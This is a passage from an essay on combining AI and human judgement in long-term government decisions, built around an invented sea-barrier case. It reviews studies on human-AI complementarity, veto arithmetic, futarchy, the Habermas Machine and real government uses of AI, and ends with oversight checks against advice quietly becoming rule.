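Here the limit is a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. Above that, giving the officials' forecast any weight makes the answer worse, and the minister should ignore it, which is also the conclusion of the track-record argument.

### Adding to one's own reasons

Lange objects that even a very reliable AI's answer may not take into account everything the user knows, and that the AI's past success can make it look infallible. If the answer comes without reasons, a user who discards her own reasons is left with none. Experts who always defer may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Lange therefore holds a *total evidence* view, on which the user weighs the AI's answer together with her other reasons, usually giving it a lot of weight.

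| Ground | How it could arise in the sea barrier case |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable | The AI has a good record on floods within a year, but none on floods a century away |
| The AI shows bias or repeated errors | Its estimate rises when officials hint that they want the barrier |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | Hydrologists with an equally good record give 0.6 |
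| The user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider | An official finds a log showing that the tide gauge was broken in 1911 |

If none of these applies, Lange says the user should defer. This makes the view closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. A supporter of pre-emption could accept the grounds about proven reliability, bias and rival authorities, because each is a reason to doubt that the AI is the best authority on the question. The main disagreement is about the broken gauge, where a supporter of pre-emption will worry that officials nearly always think they know something the AI has missed.

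Officials can often settle this with an AI by giving it the log and asking again, as Lange suggests. If its estimate falls to 0.6, the disagreement is resolved. If the estimate stays at 0.8 because the AI had already discounted the 1911 reading, officials who lowered it themselves would be counting the same evidence twice.

The lack of a proven record is a harder problem, because it affects almost every forecast about the next century. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference. But the officials have no proven record of forecasting that far ahead either, so a minister who doesn't defer to the AI has no reason to defer to them instead.

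### Combining 0.8 and 0.6

The minister could compromise by averaging the two estimates equally, which gives a 70% chance of a flood. At a discount rate of 2%, the barrier is worth building only if that chance is above about 72%, so by that average she shouldn't build it. She should build only if she gives the AI's estimate more than about 62% of the weight, and she has no century-long record from which to calculate that weight.

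An average can also be the wrong way to combine the figures. Suppose both sides would have given even odds before looking at any evidence. The AI's evidence raised the odds of a flood to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The officials' evidence, which was separate, raised them to 1.5 to 1, or 0.6. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the two odds and get 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86, so the officials' lower figure would be a reason to raise the AI's.

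If the officials merely read the same tide records less carefully, the minister should stay at 0.8. If they saw everything the AI saw and also found the log, she should probably move to 0.6. So before choosing any weights, she should ask both sides to list the evidence they used.

### Whether people improve on AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested how well people perform when they add their own judgement to an AI's. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

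When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers found both patterns in experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
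| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this ability mattered a great deal.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Still, the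 new studies barely overlap with the old ones and show the same pattern.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two forecasters is a demanding test, because researchers find out which is better by looking at the results. The minister can't do this for a forecast about the 2120s. She might sensibly accept a combination that is slightly worse than the AI if it protects her against being wrong about which forecaster is better.

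*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study of business forecasts, is a stronger warning against adding human judgement. The researchers asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All of them worked from the same 500-word summaries while fundraising was still under way. The best AI's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. Combining those two rankings lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67, an effect the researchers call an "augmentation trap".

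The trap may be smaller outside this experiment. The investors had no information that the AI lacked, and the researchers merged finished rankings without letting anyone discuss them. They also identified the best AI after the results were in. When they tested the models on a second set of projects, the order changed considerably, so a buyer could easily have chosen a different model.

Overall accuracy can also hide a group's ability to recognise exceptional options, even if it ranks ordinary ones badly. The managers' combined ranking was statistically no better than chance, with a correlation of 0.19. Yet the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's choices raised 50% as much.

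Some combined forecasts do beat both of their sources, as when Alur and colleagues added AI forecasts to market prices. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes two studies of people working with AI. In a field experiment, human input made retail demand forecasts more accurate when conditions were stable and horizons were long. In the other study, experts and AI together gave better estimates of how long tasks would take. These results are encouraging for planning, though long horizons in retail are far shorter than a century.

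*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told it to be overconfident. This is a reason to give forecasters an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that forecasters with an assistant do better than a good AI alone.

### Over-reliance and misplaced override

People can spoil a joint decision by accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or rejecting it when it is right (*misplaced override*).

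*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were much better at accepting an AI's good answers than at catching its bad ones. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. This is worrying for a minister who hopes that her officials will catch the AI's mistakes.

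The size of an override seems to matter. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small human adjustments to the computer's forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. One plausible explanation is that people made large changes when they knew something specific and small ones when the number merely felt wrong. An official who wants to lower 0.8 to 0.75 because it seems high should probably leave it at 0.8, but one who has found the broken-gauge log has a reason to make a much larger change.

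Telling officials to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem, because they will accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and officials reverse ten of its answers at random. On average, they will spoil eight correct answers and fix two wrong ones. To improve on the AI's results, they must pick out answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, even though only one in five is wrong overall.

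### What complementarity requires

*Complementarity* means that people and AI together decide better than either would alone. It requires that they make different mistakes and that there is some way to tell whose answer to trust in each case. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a mathematical version of these conditions for rules that combine finished answers according to how confident each side is. The result doesn't cover discussion, in which people and AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

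If an AI is right 80% of the time, officials are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 8% of questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore be right 92% of the time. Someone who couldn't tell which to believe on a given question could do no better than always follow the AI and be right 80% of the time. Any improvement on 80% depends on knowing when to believe the officials instead.

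Attempts to choose between people's answers and the AI's have gained very little. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions about AI safety correctly and the AI answered 65.3%, but they missed different ones. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored more than ten percentage points above both, but the methods tested added little to the AI's score. Xu and colleagues had less room for improvement, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of their questions. Choosing answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide because it was similar whether its answer was right or wrong.

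People and AI also share many mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's and GPT-5's predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments and found a correlation of 0.22 between their errors. It reports a correlation of 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench, but the human forecasts there had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%, so the 0.96 deserves little weight.

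When the researchers told GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian about the social-science experiments, its own predictions got worse, but its errors tended to run opposite to people's. Combining these predictions with people's gave a forecast about 4% more accurate than combining GPT-5's ordinary answers with people's. The gain is small, but it shows that a more accurate AI can be a less useful adviser. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* makes the same point about groups of forecasters, where a weaker member with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already think.

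Byun and Wilder also show why it matters that nobody knows how good an AI is at century-long forecasts. Officials who know exactly how the AI's errors relate to their own can benefit from any new information in its forecast. If they are unsure how accurate it is, they can guarantee an improvement only if its errors are unrelated or opposed to theirs, or if the AI is good enough, and their own forecasts poor enough, to make up for the mistakes they share.

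The minister cannot use past outcomes to decide whose forecast to trust on the sea barrier. She can still judge who is better placed to answer each part of the question. The AI can compare thousands of tide records, while a local engineer may know that a dune has started to collapse. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the division of work may not explain the better results.

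### When a veto pays

A human veto can be worth having even if it makes decisions less accurate overall, because approving a bad policy can do far more harm than rejecting a good one. This applies whether or not people have a right to a veto.

Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, half of them good. The AI judges 80% of the proposals correctly, people judge 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The government can let the AI decide alone, or approve a proposal only if both the AI and people judge it good.

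| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80 of 100 |
| Both must approve | 24 of 50 (48%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 70 of 100 |

The veto stops six bad proposals but also blocks 16 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad approval is more than about 2.7 times the benefit from a good one. If the harm is more than six times the benefit, the four bad proposals that get past the veto outweigh the 24 good ones, and the government would do better to approve nothing.

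The break-even cost comes from a simple formula:

break-even cost = (good ÷ bad proposals among those the AI approves) × (share of those good ones that people reject ÷ share of those bad ones that people reject)

In the example, the break-even cost is (40 ÷ 10) × (40% ÷ 60%), or about 2.7. If only ten of the 100 proposals were good, the AI would approve eight good ones and 18 bad ones, and the break-even cost would fall to about 0.3. A veto is therefore more useful when most proposals are bad.

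Over-reliance on the AI can make the veto worthless. Suppose the AI is so persuasive that people reject only a fifth of what it approves, and are as likely to reject good policies as bad ones. Their veto is then no better than rejecting policies at random. The break-even cost rises to 4, and at any higher cost the government would do better to approve nothing than to rely on this veto.

A veto that only delays proposals does much less harm. If a fuller review always approves the 16 good proposals, and the delay loses a tenth of each one's benefit, the break-even figure falls from 2.7 to about 0.27, not counting the resources the review uses. Reviewers make mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

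### The amateur and the chess champion

Bentham's Bulldog argues that once AI makes better decisions than people, giving humans a veto would be like letting a "rank amateur" overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

The argument is correct about accuracy. Even in the example above, where the AI is far from perfect, the veto reduces the number of correct decisions from 80 to 70. The argument also gets stronger as AI improves. If the AI judged 99% of proposals correctly and people still judged 60% correctly, the veto would be worthwhile only if approving a bad proposal did more than 66 times as much harm as approving a good one did good. The amateur would also be likely to forbid a brilliant queen sacrifice, much as Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject AI's most important moral advice. If people reject good proposals more often than bad ones, giving them a veto is not worthwhile.

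Magnus Carlsen's superiority at chess is unusually easy to establish because he has played thousands of games with known results, and everyone agrees that the aim is to win. Csaszar and colleagues, whose results favour AI, note that chess is a single, well-defined game, while strategic decisions vary widely and have no undisputed human champion. Nobody has measured a success rate for an AI's decisions about the next century.

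A modest doubt about that rate makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI judges 99% of proposals correctly, and a 10% chance that it judges only 60% correctly, the same as people. The break-even cost then falls from 66 to about 13. It would fall further if the worse possibility were an AI that favoured bad proposals, and a human veto would look more sensible.

Mistakes and vetoes also have different consequences in chess and in policy. A bad chess move can lose no more than the game, and an amateur who forbids a move must allow another before the clock runs out. A government that rejects a proposal can often leave things as they are and reconsider. This isn't always safe, since a town that rejects every flood defence has in effect chosen to stay exposed. When doing nothing could be the catastrophe, the power to veto action doesn't protect against it.

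Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that people working with chess engines could once beat stronger engines, and expects a similar period for high-stakes decisions. It is hard to know when that period has ended. Chess players could find out by playing more games. A ministry could do something similar for flood warnings by recording each veto and checking within days whether it was right, but it can't check decisions about barriers meant to last a century that quickly.

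Mistakenly vetoing the sea barrier would do fairly little harm as long as a later government could reverse the veto. The flood in this case is 100 years away, so waiting five years to gather more evidence would leave plenty of time to build. Mistakenly approving the barrier would cost 10 billion and might destroy the marsh for good.

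## Assigning roles in a long-term policy decision

A human veto is only one way to divide a decision between people and AI. A government also has to settle who sets the aims, who makes the forecasts and who is accountable for the result.

| Arrangement | People's part | AI's part | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials choose | Choose among the options | Analyses the options | Somebody is clearly answerable | Officials approve whatever the AI recommends |
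| Vote on values, bet on beliefs | Set the aims and how to measure them | Supplies forecasts that select the policy | Wishful thinking has less effect on the forecasts | The measure leaves out something people value |
| Mediated citizens' assembly | Give opinions, criticise drafts and vote | Drafts statements of common ground | Groups find agreement quickly | People agree on something false |
| Opposing AIs | Judge the arguments | Argue rival cases | Weak claims come to light | The better debater wins, or all the AIs share a mistake |
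| AI decides within legal limits | Write the limits | Makes every decision inside them | Decisions are fast and consistent | Conditions change but the limits don't |

In most governments that use AI for policy, the AI recommends and a minister decides. If the minister chooses badly, voters can remove her government. The weakness is that when a recommendation comes with the reasons already written, an official has to do extra work to reject it but none to accept it.

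### Betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the second arrangement, which he called *futarchy*, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on what that measure would be if a proposed policy passed and, separately, if it was rejected. The market would cancel the bets whose condition wasn't met and return the stakes. If prices clearly predicted higher welfare with the policy, it would become law. The traders don't have to be human, so an accurate AI could do much of the betting.

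Suppose parliament defines an index of coastal welfare, and prediction-market prices imply a value of 104 with the sea barrier and 100 without it. The barrier goes ahead, even if the minister dislikes it. Anyone who thinks the prices are wrong can profit by correcting them, which is a better incentive than most advisers have. But if the index leaves out the tidal marsh, traders have no financial incentive to point that out.

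The scheme works poorly for century-long policies. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a flood in 100 years at 0.8 when the market price implies 0.6. If it bets on the flood, it can expect to gain a third of its stake. Over a century, that is about 0.29% a year on top of any interest the stake earns, which is too little to attract much money. Traders could sell earlier, but only at a price that depends on what other traders then believe. The market could instead pay out based on something measurable within ten years, such as house prices near the estuary, though these may be a poor guide to flood damage in the next century.

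Futarchy's prices are also conditional forecasts, so they can make sea barriers look harmful merely because governments build them when the sea is rising fast. This problem shrinks if prices alone decide, because traders can then no longer infer from the decision what ministers privately know, but it returns if ministers can override the market.

### Opposing AIs and legal limits

A minister who has read one AI's case for the barrier could ask a second AI to argue against it and a third to argue for moving the coastal towns inland. Each AI would read the others' cases, pick out the weakest claim and name the evidence that would settle it. A coastal engineer could then check only the few disputed claims.

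The minister can have the systems swap sides to check whether she is being persuaded by the evidence or by debating skill. If the case for the barrier persuades her whichever system argues it, the evidence probably favours the barrier. If the same system persuades her on both sides, she has learned only which system argues better. Swapping sides won't expose a mistake that all the systems share, which is a risk even with models from different companies.

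The Maeslant Barrier's computer already decides when to close the gates, within fixed limits. As the sea rises, the gates will close more often under the same rule, a modest effect that the designers foresaw. An AI with wider powers could stay within every legal limit for decades while the effects of its decisions moved far from what parliament intended. The law granting those powers should therefore state its purpose as well as the AI's limits and an expiry date.

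### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, the best-known tool for helping citizens find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

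Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then uses those predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the leading statements. Participants rank them and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce a revised set for another vote.

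Suppose five residents discuss the sea barrier, and the machine has drafted three statements: one supporting a solid barrier, one supporting a barrier with gates that keep the marsh tidal, and one opposing any barrier.

| Predicted ranking | Residents |
|---|---|
| Solid, gated, none | 2 |
| None, gated, solid | 2 |
| Gated, solid, none | 1 |

The gated barrier has the fewest first choices, but three of the five residents prefer it to a solid barrier and three prefer it to no barrier, so it wins by beating each rival in a direct vote. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people strongly endorsed.

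To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a skilled mediator.

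The effect on disagreement matters more for policy. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every 100 moving from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

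Views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI, who consults each person privately. A ministry with one small group to consult could therefore use a human mediator. The AI has a clearer advantage when there are hundreds of groups, because it produces statements in seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

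Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine ignored minority views. People with the minority view made up 29% of the average group, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The machine then ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine as finding common ground among people who are already informed. The lack of fact-checking would be a serious gap in the sea barrier case. If five residents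 all wrongly believe that the barrier will also stop the river from flooding, the machine could write a false statement that they all endorse.

Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe remaining disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. That is a reasonable reply, but a system that selects statements for endorsement may favour those that leave out a point on which nobody will give way. A ministry should ask for a separate statement of residents' remaining disagreements.

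The same paper cites Palomo Hernández's argument that designing such systems involves value choices. For example, an earlier version of the machine could give every participant equal weight or consider only the most dissatisfied one. The second rule would let one fishing family block a statement that everybody else supported. The minister or parliament should choose between such rules, not the company that supplies the software.

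The machine was tested only on small groups, although its developers expect the method to scale to hundreds of people. A later paper, *Habermolt* (2026), points out that people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save residents a lot of time, but it would also remove much of the reason for holding an assembly, because residents whose representatives reached a compromise wouldn't have heard the arguments or changed their own minds. AI representatives seem more useful for finding out which questions residents should spend their time on.

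### What governments do now

Some government uses of AI are clerical, while others influence what a government aims for. An official can tell them apart by asking what would have changed if the AI's output had been different. The help was clerical if only the wording or the time taken would have changed, but the AI influenced the decision if the minister would have pursued a different aim or never heard of an option.

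The UK's Consult tool is a borderline case. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes how officials used it in 2025 for a review of the water sector. The government says the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that using such tools across its departments could save 75,000 days of work a year.

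Those 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Sampling is a sensible way to check common themes but can miss rare ones. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 responses came from one fishing village. If the experts read 1,320 randomly chosen responses, at one a minute, they would have about a 27% chance of seeing none from the village. If the AI had also missed the village's objection, the minister might never hear of it. The tool's task is clerical, but a mistake like that would affect the policy.

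AI also makes it easy to write objections, which is a new problem for consultations. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, notes that a British tool already helps people object to planning applications. He suggests limiting each citizen to one response. Without such a limit, a count of AI-sorted responses is poor evidence of what the public wants.

Legislatures mostly use AI for clerical work, though some of the tasks could affect the content of laws. Stokel-Walker reported these uses in February 2026.

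| Place | AI's task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups similar amendments and flags possible attempts to delay a vote | In use |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Analyses and classifies legislative material | In use and expanding |
| New Zealand's drafting office | Writes first drafts of notes explaining each clause | Trial |
| Estonia's parliament | Would check bills for mistakes | Suggested by the prime minister |
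| US federal government | Would draft supporting text for new rules | Planned |

The Estonian proposal came after an AI tool built by a member of the public found errors in draft legislation that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Finding a loophole leaves the law's aim unchanged, and a lawyer can confirm the mistake by reading the clause. The American plan carries more risk because the supporting text is supposed to give the government's reasons. If officials choose a rule and have an AI write the reasons afterwards, those reasons don't explain the choice. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that judges can strike down rules made without the required procedures.

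Britain has used AI for more than clerical work. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that an act of parliament already contains text written by a language model, and that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in its June 2025 Spending Review. Checking bids for missing figures would be clerical, but judging whether hospitals or prisons made the better case would influence the government's priorities, even if ministers approved every figure. A government that uses AI in this way should publish the instructions it gave the system.

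Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) reports that he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the exact opposite. His spokesman said he didn't enter security-sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI, objected that using AI for simple things can lead to overconfidence in it. She added that Swedes hadn't voted for rule by ChatGPT.

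Asking for opposing arguments is one of the better ways to use a chatbot, and Kristersson still made the decisions himself. But consulting it could influence his aims as well as his wording, and voters can't judge that influence unless he records what he asked and what he changed as a result. Parliament approved him as prime minister again on 30 November 2026 (Riksdagen, *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister*, 2026). bzh.life's *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців* reports that the Government Offices had already blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers on 26 October, for information security. Staff can still use Microsoft Copilot, and can reach both blocked services through a platform called Intric, so the block doesn't stop them from asking an AI for a second opinion.

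In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence and gave it a role in public procurement. The move was much less radical than it sounds, but BiEPAG (2025) objected that the appointment had no constitutional basis and that no independent watchdog could examine how the system worked.

A year later, Diella's part in awarding contracts was still unclear. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that officials had barely finished the technical specifications, and that the government had never named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors are also investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella, though they have found no sign that anyone used Diella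 for fraud.

In November 2026, Albania's government presented a new procurement model. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama announced that work on the new electronic system was ready to start. Diella would oversee drafting specifications, calculating spending limits and evaluating bids, while humans would make the decisions. Diella could still have considerable influence, because a specification can rule out all but one bidder before anyone compares prices. An AI's job title is a poor guide to how much it influences policy, since Albania's AI minister doesn't yet award contracts, while British officials have used AI on a national budget without having an AI minister.

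### The sea barrier from question to review

A government that wants advice from AI without gradually handing decisions over to it needs a procedure that makes someone responsible for every step. The table gives one for the sea barrier.

| Step | Person answerable | Failure they would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Head of the ministry's staff | Leaving out a serious option |
| Set the aims | Minister | Letting an adviser choose them |
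| Obtain the human forecast | Chief hydrologist | Looking at the AI's figure first |
| Obtain the AI forecast | Head of the forecasting unit | Hinting at the desired answer |
| Vary the value judgements | Chief economist | Missing an assumption that reverses the result |
| Decide | Minister | The decision |
| Record the reasons | Minister's private secretary | An incomplete file |
| Fix review dates and triggers | Auditor general | A missed review |
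| Keep the ability to reverse | Chief engineer | Losing the staff, data or equipment needed |

None of these people will be in office in 100 years, so each duty belongs to the post. A new chief engineer should inspect what the last one left and sign for it, much as a new treasurer checks the accounts.

The head of staff starts by asking how the country should protect the estuary over the next century, because asking whether to build the barrier would exclude the alternatives. Officials list their options before they see the AI's. Suppose the AI adds raising the existing dykes but omits moving the lowest streets inland, which the officials had included. The ministry keeps both options and gives the public a month to suggest others.

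The minister then sets the aims before anyone sees the forecasts, so that nobody can adjust the aims to get a preferred result. She asks an assembly of residents to hear from engineers, fishers and taxpayers, and an AI mediator helps the residents draft their conclusions. Suppose they want to keep the marsh tidal and think a flood a century from now should count for a good deal, but less than one today. The chief economist translates their view of future floods into discount rates between 1% and 3%, and the residents check some examples to see whether those rates reflect what they meant. The minister can reject their conclusions if she publishes her reasons.

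The hydrologist and the forecasting unit receive the same records and give sealed forecasts to the auditor general. If the hydrologist saw the AI's estimate of 0.8 first, he or she might raise an estimate of 0.6 to 0.75, and the minister would mistake copying for independent agreement. Both also forecast the chance of a flood under every option, list their evidence and predict the local sea level in ten years.

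After the auditor opens the forecasts, the teams exchange evidence. Suppose the officials share the log of the broken tide gauge, and the AI's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 once the 1911 reading is excluded. The AI's analysis shows that dredging has let storm surges travel further up the estuary, and the officials raise their estimate from 0.6 to 0.65. All four figures stay in the file, because the revised pair alone would not show how far apart the teams began.

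The economist now varies the value judgements. With the discounting method used earlier, the barrier pays for itself at rates below about 1.96% on the AI's revised forecast and 1.89% on the officials'. The choice of forecaster now makes almost no difference, but whether the barrier pays for itself still depends on which rate between 1% and 3% is used. More forecasting is therefore unlikely to help the minister much. She has to decide how much weight to give the flood, or find an option that is reasonable across the range.

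Suppose, in this invented case, that the AI recommends building at once, but the minister spends an extra 0.3 billion on securing the land and finishing the design, and delays construction for five years. Postponing the 10 billion cost saves about 0.5 billion in present value at a discount rate of 1%, and 0.9 billion at 2%, so waiting saves more than the extra 0.3 billion even if the barrier is eventually built. At 3%, the barrier isn't worth building on either forecast, and the 0.3 billion buys only the chance to change course. If smaller floods could come sooner, delay would cost more, and she might reasonably build now.

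When the decision-maker rejects the AI's advice, her private secretary adds her reasons to the file, along with the names of the officials who disagreed with her and the evidence that would change her mind. A one-page version for residents should let a fisher see how much weight the marsh received and object to that weighting.

The auditor general sets a review every five years, along with triggers for an earlier one. The best triggers help show which of the rival forecasts is more accurate. Suppose the officials forecast a sea-level rise of 4 centimetres in ten years and the AI forecasts 8. A rise of more than 6 centimetres, averaged over several years to smooth out unusual storms, would trigger a review. So would a 25% increase in construction costs, or a new AI model whose estimate from the old file differs by more than 0.1. Once a trigger is met, the minister must make a new decision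 within six months. She can keep the policy, but she has to give reasons based on the new evidence.

The chief engineer has to keep the policy reversible in practice. The ministry needs its own copy of the tide records and staff who can produce a forecast without the AI. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries about outages, sudden changes to models, and suppliers gaining leverage over governments. The Swedish block shows how quickly officials can lose access to a familiar tool, even when their own government makes the change. If construction begins, the engineer should leave until last any work that would harm the marsh, and fit gates that people can operate by hand.

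### Signs that advice has become rule

An AI can end up making a government's decisions even though no one gave it the authority. Goldhaber, who is hopeful about AI advisers, accepts that even systems without full autonomy could start a gradual shift of power away from human decision-makers. A ministry can check its own files for signs of this shift.

The first sign is that nobody records a disagreement with the AI. Suppose officials working alone would disagree with it on one question in ten. If the questions are unrelated, the chance of 50 decisions in a row without a disagreement is about 0.5%. The questions may simply have been easy, but officials may also be seeing the AI's answer first, or may have to fill out a form only when they reject it. The auditor can test this by having officials answer some questions before they see the AI's answers. If disagreements reappear, officials had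 been keeping them to themselves or had stopped forming their own views.

Lost skill is harder to notice because the work still gets done. Junior engineers learn to forecast floods by drafting forecasts that seniors correct. If the AI writes the drafts, the seniors can still catch its mistakes, but nobody learns to replace them. If a ministry has 12 engineers who can forecast unaided, loses one each year and trains no more, it will have none after 12 years, which is 88 years before the flood in the sea barrier case. Officials would then have no independent basis for rejecting the AI's advice, and rejecting proposals at random is no protection (see the earlier veto calculation).

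To prevent this, the ministry can hold a yearly exercise in which engineers forecast next winter's water levels without AI. The ministry should score their forecasts against the actual levels and against their own past results. The engineers need to remain good enough to recognise when the AI's answer needs checking, even if they can't beat it. If their scores fall for several years, junior staff should go back to writing some of the forecasts themselves.

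Reviews that never change anything are a weaker sign of a problem, since a good policy may need few changes. If each review had a one-in-five chance of finding something to change, ten in a row would find nothing to change about 11% of the time. It is much more worrying if the minister repeats her old reasons after the sea level passes a trigger, or if the reviewers ask the AI whether its earlier advice was sound and copy its reply into their report.

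The auditor general can test the reviewers by planting an error in a copy of the file, such as a tide reading a metre too high. If the reviewers approve the file, the ministry should stop relying on the AI for that policy until it has people who can review the advice properly.
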